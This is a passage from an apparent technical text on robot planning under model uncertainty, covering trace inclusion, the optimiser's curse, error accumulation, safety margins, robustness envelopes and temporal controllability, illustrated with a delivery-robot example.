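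The guarantee applies to each environment separately, so it is stronger than a guarantee about the average. A policy that earns 20 in one environment and nothing in another averages 10, but it fails a threshold of 10 in the second environment. The guarantee does not cover environments that the designer left out.

A negative answer also depends on the kind of policy the solver considers. *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five positions in a row and the goal in the middle. The robot starts at random in one of the other four. It can observe its distance from the goal but not the direction, and each move works half the time. If it must always respond to the same observation with the same action, it will never reach the goal from one of the two sides, so the expected number of steps is infinite. Choosing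 directions at random reduces this to 10. A robot that remembers its earlier moves and observations needs about 4.74 steps on average. A report that no policy exists may therefore mean only that no policy without memory exists.

### Average reward and a single run

An expected reward is an average over many runs. Suppose the robot earns 80 for getting through all three doors and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.125 × 80 = 10, so an optimiser chooses this over a job that always earns 9, even though the robot earns nothing in seven runs out of eight.

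An average does imply something about single runs if the rewards have known limits. If the reward is always between 0 and M and its average is at least ν, the probability of earning t or more, for any t below ν, is at least

(ν − t) / (M − t)

With M = 80 and ν = 10, the robot has at least a 6.7 per cent chance of earning 5 or more. This lower bound is useful only when ν is close to M. The beetle earns 1 for reaching the target and nothing otherwise, and its threshold is also 1. If the threshold is met, the beetle reaches the target with probability 1, although a particular run may take very long.

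The designer can control what happens in individual runs by setting a minimum probability of success. Even with a high minimum, a failure can become likely if the robot repeats the task many times. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 has about a 0.6 per cent chance of completing 100 independent runs without a failure.

The strongest protection for a single run is a hard constraint that holds for every outcome, and a designer can combine it with an expected reward. *Synthesis from LTL with Reward Optimization in Sampled Oblivious Environments* (Raskin and Tsai, 2024) does this for a system whose surroundings are known only from recorded samples and do not react to what it does. An SMT solver chooses the system's responses to the samples to maximise their average reward while ensuring that the system can still meet its hard constraints whatever happens next. Once the hard constraints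 have been analysed, it is easy to find responses that satisfy them or responses that maximise the reward, but finding responses that do both is NP-complete.

A second algorithm extends these responses to inputs that were not in the samples. The hard constraints still hold in every run, but Raskin and Tsai expect, rather than guarantee, that the high rewards will carry over. A delivery robot built this way would keep its charge at 2 or more in any traffic the model allows, but it might earn very little reward on a particular day.

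## How model error breaks a plan during execution

The proofs so far cover only executions that the transition model allows. A real robot may drain its battery at a different rate than the model assumes, meet a locked door or get in another robot's way. A model mismatch is any difference between the transition model and how the world behaves during execution. Some mismatches are harmless, but others make a provably safe plan fail on its first run.

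### When a proof carries over to the world

Take a fixed plan and a rule h that translates each real state into a state of the model. For the delivery robot, h would give the true charge of the battery and the jobs that the robot has really done. Trace inclusion is the condition that everything the real system can do while following the plan is also possible in the model. In symbols, for every sequence of real states w0, w1, …, wk that can occur while the robot follows the plan,

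h(w0), h(w1), …, h(wk) is an execution of the plan in the model.

Suppose the solver has proved that every model execution of the plan has some property, such as a charge of at least 2 at every step. Each real execution by the robot translates into one of those model executions, so it has the property too, provided the translation is accurate for everything the property depends on. If a charge of 2 in the model corresponds to a real charge of 1.8, the proof shows only that the real charge never falls below 1.8.

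The argument needs a proof about *every* model execution of the plan, and a witness is only one execution. If the model allows no other execution of the plan, as with the original robot, whatever holds for the witness carries over to real runs. In the traffic example, the witness for *far, near* had light traffic, but the model also allows heavy traffic. A real run in heavy traffic would therefore satisfy trace inclusion and still break the charge limit.

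A "no plan exists" answer needs trace inclusion for every plan of at most k actions, because it rules them all out. A pessimistic model may not provide this. Suppose the designer enters 3 units for the near job when it really uses 1. The plan *far, near* is still safe, and the robot returns with 4 units instead of the predicted 2. But the solver will report that the robot can't do all three jobs in three steps, although they would use only 8 units and leave exactly 2. If the designer had entered a range from 1 to 3, the model would have covered the real robot and the solver would not have given this false answer.

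A property proved for a model can also hold for the real system without trace inclusion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) discusses a proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. The proof assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls do lose speed, so they depart from the model at the first bounce and the proof doesn't apply to them. The height limit still holds, and a model that allowed any loss of speed would have covered real balls.

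### Weaker and stronger forms of the condition

The charge limit needs less than full trace inclusion. It is enough that, at each step, the charges possible in the model include every charge possible in reality. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare this condition with two stricter ones:

| Condition | What the model must reproduce | What carries over |
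|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every value that sensors could measure at each step | Limits on single values, such as a charge of at least 2 |
| Trace conformance | Every sequence of measured values | Also properties that connect different steps |
| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of measured values together with the system's internal states | Also properties of the internal states |

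To see how the first two rows differ, suppose a model assumes that a lift either works all day or is broken all day, while the real lift can fail at noon. The model allows both "working" and "broken" at any given hour, so reachset conformance holds. But the model also implies that a lift that works in the morning will work in the afternoon, which is false of the real lift, and a robot that relied on this could be stranded upstairs.

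Nobody can list everything a real machine might do. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient for safety properties to carry over, but notes that engineers can only check it for the measurements they have, not prove it in general. Lützow and colleagues therefore settle for a probability. They keep an existing model and widen its uncertainty just enough to cover a set of recorded movements. With n recordings and d adjustable sources of uncertainty, the resulting model covers a new movement with an average probability of at least

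1 − d / (n + 1)

One test of this method used half-second segments of measurements from a KUKA industrial robot. With 200 segments and d = 7, the guaranteed average coverage is about 96.5 per cent. On new segments, coverage was at most about one percentage point below the guarantee. The guarantee applies only while the robot works under the same conditions as in the recordings, so a heavier load or a worn gearbox could invalidate it.

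### Seven kinds of error

The table gives an example of each main kind of mismatch. The robot follows the plan *far, near* unless otherwise stated.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong initial state | The robot starts with a charge of 9, not 10 | It ends with 1, below the limit of 2 |
| Missing precondition | The near customer's gate needs a code that the robot doesn't have | The robot can't finish the near job |
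| Wrong effect size | Every trip uses 10 per cent more charge than in the model | The robot ends with 1.2 |
| Wrong duration | The far job takes 50 minutes instead of 40, and the near customer, ten minutes away, leaves after 55 | The robot arrives after 60 minutes, too late |
| Other agents | In *far, recharge, near, small*, another robot occupies the charger, so the recharge has no effect | The charge falls to 2 after the near job and to 0 after the small one |
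| Faulty perception | The robot's camera mistakes a neighbour's door for the far customer's | The robot records the job as done, but the parcel is at the wrong address |
| Wrong reward | The far customer has cancelled and will pay nothing | The plan is safe but earns 4, while *near, small* would earn 6 |

Some of these errors are easier to find than others. An engineer can measure the charge used on each trip and correct the number in the model. A missing precondition is harder to find, because the model has no variable for the gate and nothing prompts anyone to check it. The wrong reward leaves the plan valid and safe, but it may not be the best plan, as claimed.

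Research on learned world models includes several cases of plans failing because of model error. A world model is a program, usually a neural network, that has learned from data to predict what will happen after an action, so it serves as the transition model. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a Pacman game in which an agent began a plan of 24 actions and a ghost caught it at action 17. The model had predicted seven more states that the agent never reached.

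*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) tests an agent with noise added to its belief about a single variable. The agent ended up in a hazard in 35 of 240 episodes and ran out of time in 8 more. In three of the four failures the paper shows, the false belief made the agent head for an inactive goal, and it walked into the hazard. In the fourth, the agent never settled on a goal and circled until time ran out. The model's total prediction error did not show which episodes would go wrong, because it combines errors in the variables that decide the agent's route with errors in variables that don't matter.

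### How far a flawed model can mislead the optimiser

A claim that a plan is optimal needs a bound on the model's error for every plan in the comparison. Trace inclusion for the chosen plan is not enough, because optimality also depends on how well the alternatives would have performed.

Write V(p) for the reward that plan p would really earn and M(p) for the reward it earns in the model. Suppose the two never differ by more than Δ. Let a be the plan the solver chooses, which has the highest M, and let b be the plan that is really the best. Then:

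- V(a) ≥ M(a) − Δ, because the error for a is at most Δ.
- M(a) − Δ ≥ M(b) − Δ, because the solver found no plan with a higher M than a.
- M(b) − Δ ≥ V(b) − 2Δ, because the error for b is at most Δ.

The chosen plan is therefore within 2Δ of the best. For the robot with k = 2, the best plan in the model, *far, near*, earns 11 and the runner-up, *far, small*, earns 9. If Δ is below 1, the solver's choice is certainly right, because the gap of 2 is more than 2Δ. If Δ is 1.5, *far, near* might really earn 9.5 and *far, small* might earn 10.5, so the robot would lose 1 by following the solver's plan, which is within the bound of 3.

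The proof assumes that b is among the plans the solver compared. If the model wrongly excludes the best plan, for example because a programmer wrote > instead of ≥, the proof does not apply, however tightly Δ is bounded for the remaining plans. The robot must also be able to carry out the chosen plan.

The bound based on Δ can greatly overstate the possible loss. Suppose the designer forgets a fixed daily fee of 5. The model then overstates the reward of every plan by 5, and the bound allows for a loss of 10, but the solver still picks the best plan. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) proves a tighter bound. It first removes the part of the error that a constant shift and a rescaling can explain, since neither changes which plan ranks first. The chosen plan is then within twice the remaining error of the best plan.

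Lu and colleagues tested how much this matters with world models that predict the results of a robot's actions from images. The planners sample candidate plans instead of calling an SMT solver, but they also carry out the plan with the best prediction. The researchers ran 128 candidates for each situation in a simulator, so they knew which one the planner should have chosen. Further training reduced the prediction error by 23 per cent in two cases. In one, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block, this closed half the gap between the planner's choices and those it would have made with perfect predictions. In the other, where the robot moves a cube, the choices got no better, because training had mostly removed errors that the candidates shared.

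Across 18 combinations of model, task and training method, the drop in the remaining error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in the planner's choices, compared with 0.61 for the drop in ordinary prediction error. A model's average accuracy is therefore a weak guide to the quality of the plans it produces.

### No room for error at the optimum

Slack is the distance between a plan's predicted values and the nearest constraint. The robot's best two-step plan has none, since it ends with a charge of exactly 2, the minimum allowed. If every trip uses 10 per cent more charge than in the model, the two jobs use 5.5 and 3.3 units and leave 1.2, which breaks the constraint.

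| Plan | Reward | Predicted final charge | Final charge with 10% extra use | Extra use the plan can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far, near | 11 | 2 | 1.2 | none |
| far, small | 9 | 3 | 2.3 | 14% |
| near, small | 6 | 5 | 4.5 | 60% |

The plan with the highest reward is the only one of the three that fails. A person choosing by hand might well have picked *far, small* and never noticed that the model was wrong.

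A plan that leaves charge unused may be missing a chance to earn more, so optimisation tends to push plans towards the limit. The original robot can spend its charge only in amounts of 5, 3 and 2, which sometimes leaves a little over. Its best four-step plan, for example, never falls below 4. But suppose the robot could sell any charge left above the limit, at 1 per unit. The three plans would then be worth 11, 10 and 9, and in each of them the optimiser would sell every spare unit and finish at exactly 2. When a quantity can vary continuously and using more of it always earns more, the optimum lies exactly on the limit.

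If a plan meets a constraint with no margin, the smallest model error in the wrong direction breaks the constraint during execution. The solver is still working correctly, because nothing requires it to leave a margin unless the designer adds that requirement.

### The optimiser's curse

Optimisation also makes the predicted reward less trustworthy. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and the model's estimate for each is as likely to be too high as too low. The optimiser picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named the effect and showed that people who choose this way should expect to be disappointed on average.

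The size of the disappointment depends on the number of plans. The figures below assume that all the plans are equally good and that their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

| Number of plans | Average overestimate for the chosen plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9σ |

The overestimate grows slowly, but an SMT optimiser can easily compare millions of plans without listing them.

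Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average overestimate is never negative, even when the plans differ in value. The proof compares the chosen plan with the plan that is really the best. The chosen plan's estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and its true value is no higher, so its estimate minus its true value is at least as large. That difference averages zero for the best plan, so it averages at least zero for the chosen plan.

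The effect is smaller when one plan is clearly better than the others, because the optimiser will usually choose that plan for its true value rather than because of an error in its estimate. In a correction to their original paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) put the average overestimate for three options at 0.54σ if their true values are σ apart, and at 0.21σ if they are 2σ apart. The figures they first published, 0.22σ and 0.05σ, were much too low.

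Shared errors also reduce the overestimate. Suppose each of two equally good plans has an estimate that is off by e, upwards or downwards with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the higher estimate exceeds the true value by e/2 on average. If both plans always have the same error, that average is zero. A delivery robot's plans reuse the same few trips, so their errors are partly shared and the table overstates the effect for these plans.

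If the plans are equally good, the robot loses nothing by choosing one over another, but someone who relies on the prediction can be harmed, for instance by turning down other work. The harm is more serious with hard constraints. Suppose ten routes would each use 8.5 units of charge and leave the robot with 1.5, below the limit of 2. The model's estimates of the charge used are right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A route passes the solver's check if its estimate is 8 or less, which happens 16 per cent of the time. There is therefore an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the ten passes and the solver returns an unsafe route as safe.

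Evaluating a plan with the model that selected it cannot reveal that model's errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from *Management Science* and found that all but two relied on this kind of evaluation. They show that large false benefits can appear even with an accurate model, random assignment in the historical data, and data split into separate samples, which are three of the usual defences.

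Searching harder can widen the gap between a plan's predicted and actual results. *CriticJEPA* (2026) examined 720 situations in which a planner improved its actions in up to 90 small steps. As the search went on, the predicted results kept getting better, but the average amount by which they were too optimistic rose from 8.6 to 16.7. Most of the extra search improved the model's score but not the outcome when the agent acted. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) details a case in which an agent completed its task after four updates to a plan but failed after twelve, even though the later plan had a better score in the model.

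Other results are milder. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the predicted returns of executed plans were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 and by 2.41 to 2.56 at a horizon of 30, although the runs at the two horizons used partly different models. The paper attributes much of this to an estimate designed to err on the high side. It also found no evidence that a planner using the model's gradients exploits errors more than one that samples plans at random. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task that involves swinging a two-part pendulum upright. It explains this by the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

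### How small errors add up

Over a long plan, a model that is nearly right at every step can end up far from the truth. Let e_t be the distance between the real state and the predicted state after t steps. Two things contribute to e_{t+1}. The model makes a new error of at most ε in each step, even if it starts from the correct state. The step also carries forward the existing error, multiplied by at most L, which measures how strongly the system can magnify a small difference. Therefore

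e_{t+1} ≤ L · e_t + ε

If the initial state is correct, e_1 is at most ε, e_2 is at most ε(1 + L), and so on. After k steps,

e_k ≤ ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = ε (L^k − 1) / (L − 1)

The last form is for L ≠ 1, and for L = 1 the sum is simply kε. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| L | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | 4.43 |

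The delivery robot's charge has L = 1, because a trip uses the same amount whatever the charge was before. An error of 0.1 per trip therefore adds up to at most 2 after 20 trips. A truck reversing with a trailer has L above 1, because a small angle between the truck and trailer grows unless the driver corrects it. If L is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the plan is.

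After k steps, an error in the initial state can contribute up to L^k times its own size. With L = 1.1 and 20 steps, it can grow almost sevenfold. These figures are upper limits, and errors in opposite directions may cancel. But an optimiser tends to select plans whose errors all point the same way, because those plans have the best predicted outcomes.

Some errors are all-or-nothing, such as when a gripper drops a parcel. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of going as the model predicts, independently of the others, a plan of 50 steps has a 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, chance of going as predicted. To reach 99 per cent for the whole plan, each step would need to be about 99.98 per cent reliable. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of failure and the failures might be connected in some unknown way, the designer can count on only 50 per cent for the whole plan, because the 50 chances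 of failure can add up to 50 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to the KUKA robot, whose model covered 96.5 per cent of half-second segments. If the segments were independent, the robot would stay within the model for five seconds, or ten segments in a row, about 70 per cent of the time.

### Predicted and achieved results

Leofante and colleagues are among the few who proved plans optimal with an SMT solver and then measured their execution. They ran the plans for exploring the twelve zones in the competition's simulator, where the robots travel at speeds between 0.1 and 0.5. They timed each run and multiplied the time by the lowest speed, 0.1, to get a cautious estimate of the distance covered. On average, the estimate was 1.42 times the planned distance, with a spread of ±0.72.

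The measure is crude because it counts waiting as travel and includes only a fifth of the distance a robot covers at full speed. Leofante and colleagues attribute the difference to unforeseen events, such as two robots getting stuck or having to give way to each other, after which the control software had to adjust the plan.

They also point out that such delays occur whichever planner produced the plan. If delays lengthened every plan by the same ratio, the optimal plan would still be the best. For the layout described earlier, a ratio of 1.42 would raise the optimal plan's time from 12.6 to 17.9 and the heuristic plan's from 20.54 to 29.2. But the ratio varied widely between runs. At 2.14, which is one spread above the average, the optimal plan would take 27, longer than the heuristic plan takes without delays. The proof of optimality therefore doesn't guarantee that the optimal plan would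 be faster in a given run.

*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) suggests how much model error contributes to failed plans. It tested two world models on 150 attempts each at moving a cube to a target. For each failure, the paper compared the cost the model predicted before the robot acted with the cost the same model predicted from the observed result. A sharp rise meant that the outcome was much worse than the model had first predicted. With one model, 23.3 per cent of attempts failed with a sharp rise and 11.3 per cent failed without one. With the other model, the figures were 2.0 and 4.0 per cent. The better model removed most of the failures with a sharp rise, but some plans still failed without one.

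In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner received only the first image of its surroundings and then relied on its own predictions for up to 100 steps. When it planned five steps ahead, it succeeded in 23 per cent of episodes. Showing it the real result after every step and letting it replan raised this only to 30 per cent, while planning thirty steps ahead without new images raised it to 36 per cent. The five-step horizon therefore reduced success at least as much as accumulated error did, because it was too short to show progress towards a distant goal.

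All of these comparisons ran in simulators, which leave out some of what goes wrong with real machines, such as the Fetch robot's failure to detect a wet-floor sign.

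## Plans with a safety margin

Unused charge or time usually means less reward, so an optimiser leaves a margin only if the designer asks for one. The designer can make the constraints stricter than necessary, require the plan to work for a whole range of parameter values, or make the size of the margin an objective.

### Adding slack to the formula

Tightening the constraints is the simplest method. If the real charge after t steps can be at most e_t below the predicted charge c_t, the designer replaces the limit of 2 with

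c_t ≥ 2 + e_t

Suppose each of the delivery robot's trips may use up to 10 per cent more charge than the model predicts. The three jobs use 10 units in total in the model, so the predicted charge is never more than 1 unit too high. Any plan that keeps the predicted charge at 3 or more therefore keeps the real charge at 2 or more. With k = 2, this stricter limit excludes *far, near*, which ends with a predicted charge of 2. The solver instead returns *far, small*, which ends with 3 and earns 9.

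A single margin for all plans can be too cautious. If the robot started with 9.8 units, *far, small* would have a predicted final charge of 2.8, so the limit of 3 would exclude it, even though the robot would still finish with 2.1 if it used 10 per cent more charge than predicted. Because errors add up, a long horizon may require a margin so large that no plan meets the stricter limit. The method also works only for numerical conditions, so a designer can't use it to tighten a condition such as "the gate is unlocked".

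The second method puts the uncertain parameter into the formula. If e is the extra consumption, the solver has to answer this question:

∃ actions ∀ e from 0 to 0.1: the plan is valid and the charge never falls below 2

Questions of this form are hard in general, as the traffic example showed. This one is easy because using more charge never leaves the robot with more, so a plan that works at 10 per cent also works at every lower value. The designer can raise the charge used by the trips from 5, 3 and 2 to 5.5, 3.3 and 2.2 and solve an ordinary planning problem. With these values, *far, small* is a valid plan for the robot that starts with 9.8.

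In the third method, the designer adds a variable m, requires c_t ≥ 2 + m at every step, and maximises m. With no other objective, the robot would stay at the depot, where its margin is 8. The designer can prevent this by also requiring a reward of at least 9. With k = 2, the solver then returns *far, small* with m = 1.

Another option is a lexicographic ordering with reward first and margin second. This makes a difference at k = 4, where *far, recharge, near, small* and *far, near, recharge, small* both earn 12, but the second plan's charge drops to exactly 2 before the recharge. An optimiser that maximises only reward could return either plan. With margin as the second objective, the solver has to return a plan that still earns 12 and whose charge never falls below 4.

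### The price of robustness

A plan's tolerance is the highest extra consumption, e, at which it still meets the charge limit. As shown earlier, the tolerance is zero for *far, near* and 14.3 per cent for *far, small*. The plan *far, recharge, near, small* starts with 10 units, gains 4 and uses 10(1 + e). It must finish with at least 2, so its tolerance is 20 per cent.

Slack in units of charge is a poor guide to tolerance. The four-step plan has twice as much slack as *far, small* (2 units against 1) but less than 1.5 times the tolerance, because it also uses more charge.

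The price of robustness is the reward the designer gives up by insisting on a plan that tolerates a certain error. The table shows the best reward the robot can guarantee if every trip uses extra charge up to the percentage in the first column:

| Extra use | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| up to 10% | 9 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| up to 30% | 7 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
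| up to 60% | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| up to 70% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A 10 per cent margin reduces the reward by 2 for k = 2, by 1 for k = 3 and not at all for k = 4. The loss is smaller at longer horizons because the robot has time to recharge. With a 70 per cent margin, the far job would use 8.5 units and the robot could not do it even with a full battery, so the reward falls sharply at every horizon.

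### Margins for more complicated requirements

A plan may have to meet many requirements at different times, and the designer then needs a way to combine their margins into one number. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides one. It describes requirements on quantities that change over time, and gives each requirement a robustness value, which is positive if the plan meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if the plan breaks it:

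| Requirement | Robustness value |
|---|---|
| v ≥ a | v − a |
| v ≤ a | a − v |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the lower of the two values |
| A or B | the higher of the two values |
| A always holds during a period | the lowest value of A in that period |
| A eventually holds during a period | the highest value of A in that period |

One example is the requirement "the charge is always at least 2, and the reward eventually reaches 6", over two steps. For *far, small*, the charges are 10, 5 and 3, which exceed 2 by 8, 3 and 1, so the first part has the value 1, the smallest of these. The rewards are 0, 7 and 9, which differ from 6 by −6, 1 and 3, so the second part has the value 3, the largest of these. The whole requirement has the lower of the two parts' values, 1.

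The plan still meets the requirement if every quantity in the real execution differs from its predicted value by less than 1. The difference between each quantity and its threshold then changes by less than 1, and taking the lowest or highest of several such differences cannot increase that change.

Taking the minimum of the margins can hide useful slack when they measure different things. If the reward has to reach 9 instead of 6, *far, small* has a charge margin of 1 and a reward margin of 0, while *far, near* has a charge margin of 0 and a reward margin of 2. Both plans have a robustness value of 0, but only *far, small* tolerates extra consumption. The designer can avoid this by making the reward an ordinary hard constraint and maximising only the charge margin.

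Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, gave this maximisation problem to an OMT solver. They encode the definitions above directly. For example, they represent the highest of several values as a new variable that must be at least as large as every value and equal to one of them.

Their problems involve teams of robots that move between regions of a map. A typical task requires a robot with an infrared sensor to spend two time units in a green region within the first five steps, and a robot with a camera to visit a blue region repeatedly for 100 steps. An integer records each robot's position at every step, with −1 for a robot travelling between regions. For each region, the formula lists the regions a robot can go to next and keeps its position at −1 throughout the trip.

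The usual method for such problems is mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimises a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers. Smith and Leahy compared Z3 with two MILP solvers, the open-source SCIP and the commercial Gurobi, on random maps and tasks:

| Solver | Plan found | Proved impossible | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 138 | 541 | 41 |
| Gurobi | 154 | 541 | 25 |
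| SCIP | 102 | 369 | 249 |

Z3 was 50 to 96 per cent faster than SCIP, depending on the number of robots and the length of the task. Gurobi was faster than Z3 overall, although Z3 did relatively better with few robots and long tasks. About three quarters of the 720 problems had no solution, so the comparison mostly reflects how quickly the solvers prove that no plan exists. On the rest, Gurobi found 16 more plans than Z3.

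Another experiment measured how long each solver took to find a new plan after a connection used by the first plan was removed. In most cases, Z3 needed less than half its original solving time. It did markedly better than the MILP solvers, which had to redo most of their work.

The margin in these experiments is the number of surplus robots. If a task needs one camera and the plan always sends two, the margin is 1, and the team can still do the task if one robot breaks down. The margin doesn't measure how late the robots can arrive or how far they can stray from their routes. If a blocked corridor delays both cameras by one step, the team may miss its deadline despite the spare robot. Smith and Leahy leave margins for battery charge and path length to future work.

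### Finding out how much delay a plan can absorb

For timing errors, a designer can calculate how far the durations in a finished plan could change before the plan fails. *Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans* (Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues, 2019) defines a robustness envelope as the set of all parameter values for which the plan remains valid. The robot's tolerance of 14.3 per cent for *far, small* is the upper end of an envelope with one parameter.

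Their example is an exploration robot that drives to a site to collect data and then to a second site to transmit the data. The first drive takes at least 60 minutes, and the robot must arrive within 100. The second takes at least 120 minutes and must take no more than 200. Driving uses 0.4 per cent of the battery per minute, which allows 250 minutes in total. If d1 and d2 are the durations of the two drives, the envelope is:

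- 60 ≤ d1 ≤ 100
- d2 ≥ 120
- d1 + d2 ≤ 250

The 200-minute limit on the second drive never matters, because the battery runs out first. The third line shows that the two drives share their slack. If the first takes 60 minutes, the second can take 190, but if the first takes 100, the second can take only 150.

To compute an envelope, Cashmore and colleagues replace the fixed durations in the planning formula with parameters. Let X stand for all the other variables. A set of parameter values belongs to the envelope if it makes this formula true:

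∃X (timing ∧ effects) ∧ ∀X ((timing ∧ effects) → (conditions ∧ goal))

The first part requires at least one execution to be possible. Without it, parameter values that allow no execution would count as valid. The second part requires every possible execution to meet all the conditions and reach the goal. Quantifier elimination then removes X and leaves a formula that contains only the parameters, like the three lines above.

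This procedure can take doubly exponential time. For plans that control an electricity generator, it took 11 seconds on the smallest problem and 542 seconds on the third smallest when there was one parameter. With four parameters, it did not finish any generator problem within 30 minutes. It was much faster on plans for a solar-powered rover, where problems with four parameters took 8 to 68 seconds.

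A robot can use an envelope more easily if each duration has its own fixed range. In the example, the designer could choose 60 to 100 minutes for the first drive and 120 to 150 for the second. These ranges form a box inside the envelope, and any combination of values from them is safe. The designer could instead fix the first drive at 60 minutes and allow 120 to 190 for the second. Both boxes have a total width of 70 minutes, so the designer has to decide which drive is more likely to be late.

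Cashmore, Cimatti and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Anytime Computation and Execution of Decoupled Robustness Envelopes for Temporal Plans*, find such a box without computing the whole envelope:

1. Start with a box that contains only the planned durations.
2. Extend one side of the box and ask an SMT solver whether the new box still lies inside the envelope.
3. If it does, keep the extension. If not, try another side.
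4. When a parameter's range cannot grow in either direction, halve the step for that parameter. Stop when all the steps are small enough.

For the first drive, the algorithm would try to raise the upper limit from 60 to 120 minutes, which fails, and then to 90, which works. After several smaller steps it would stop just below 100. The user can interrupt the search at any time, because every box it keeps is safe. On a set of delivery problems with up to 33 parameters, the new method solved 15 within an hour each, while the older method solved three.

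They also tested the boxes in simulated deliveries with deadlines, where the robots replanned whenever a duration fell outside its range. With one duration as a parameter, the robots completed 92.2 per cent of the deliveries. The best of the simpler rules, which replanned only when a duration was more than 60 per cent off, completed 78.8 per cent. With five parameters, the figures were 63.0 and 44.5 per cent. The simpler rules did better the more deviation they allowed, and none allowed more than 60 per cent, so a looser rule might have narrowed the gap.

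### Durations the planner cannot choose

A planner may be able to choose when each action starts but not how long it takes. If the designer knows the range of possible durations, they can ask for a strong plan, which has fixed start times and reaches the goal for any durations in that range. Cimatti, Do and colleagues (2017) study this problem in *Strong Temporal Planning with Uncontrollable Durations*.

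In their example, a rover needs 10 to 15 time units to drive to a site and 5 to 8 to transmit data from there. The site is too hot until time 15, and the receiving satellite is visible from 14 to 30. Planning for the worst case is not as simple here as it was for battery use, because the drive can be too short as well as too long:

| Assumed duration of the drive | Possible plan | How the plan can fail |
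|---|---|---|
| 10, the shortest | drive at 11, transmit at 22 | The drive takes 14, and the rover is still on its way at 22 |
| 15, the longest | drive at 1, transmit at 22 | The drive takes 11, and the rover arrives at 12, when the site is too hot |
| anything from 10 to 15 | drive at 6, transmit at 22 | It cannot fail within the assumed ranges |

Each constraint has its own worst case. If the rover starts at time s, the shortest drive takes 10 and must end after 15, so s + 10 > 15. The transmission has to start by 22 to finish by 30, and the longest drive takes 15 and must end before that start, so s + 15 < 22. The rover therefore has to start after 5 and before 7. If the drive could take up to 18, no start time would meet both conditions.

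Some problems have no strong plan but can still be solved if the rover can react. Suppose it must start transmitting within three time units of arriving. Its arrival time varies by five units, so no fixed start time works, but the rover can start transmitting when it arrives. Researchers call such a problem dynamically controllable. *The Dynamic Controllability of Conditional STNs with Uncertainty* (2012) explains that each decision may depend only on the durations observed so far. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) distinguishes this from strong controllability, where one fixed schedule works for every combination of durations, and from weak controllability, where every combination has a schedule that works but the rover might need to know the durations in advance.

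If the actions are already known and the constraints contain no "or", a program can check strong controllability in polynomial time. Allowing "or" makes the problem NP-hard, and *Solving strong controllability of temporal problems with uncertainty using SMT* (Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, 2015) uses an SMT solver for this case. If the actions must also be found, the problem is EXPSPACE-hard.

A strong plan can also take longer to carry out, because its start times must allow for slow actions even when those actions finish early. According to Cimatti and colleagues, Mars rover operators accept this delay. They plan for the longest possible drive time and let the rover wait if it arrives early, which works because waiting usually does little harm. Fixed times are also easier for people to check, and some spacecraft manoeuvres leave no time to adjust a plan.

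### Errors outside the assumed range

The main objection to all these methods is that a margin protects only against errors of the kind and size the designer assumed. Spare charge does not help a robot that lacks the code for a customer's gate. The optimiser also uses up any slack the new constraints leave. If the robot could sell spare charge, then under a plan designed for 10 per cent extra consumption it would sell so much that it finished with exactly 2 in the worst case, and the plan would fail at 11 per cent.

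Assuming much larger errors lowers the reward substantially, as the bottom row of the reward table shows. The designer can instead base the range on measurements. Suppose 99 recorded trips all used between 0 and 10 per cent more charge than predicted. According to the formula of Lützow and colleagues, with one adjustable quantity, a range just wide enough to cover these trips covers a new one with an average probability of at least 99 per cent. All three trips in the four-step plan fall within the range with a probability of at least 97 per cent. The plan may succeed even when a trip falls outside the range, because it tolerates errors of up to 20 per cent.

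Measuring consumption answers the objection about size only while conditions stay the same, because a range measured in summer may be too narrow in winter. It does not answer the objection about kind, because it would not reveal that a gate needs a code.

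## Monitoring, replanning and fallback actions

A runtime monitor can catch errors that a plan's safety margin doesn't cover. It checks during execution whether observed behaviour still fits the model. If the behaviour doesn't fit, the robot can make a new plan or switch to a fallback action that keeps the system safe.

### Turning an assumption into a check

The delivery robot's transition model can also serve as its monitor. The formula T(s,s′) relates the state before a step to the state after it. A solver searches for values that make T true, whereas a monitor checks whether T holds for the measured values.

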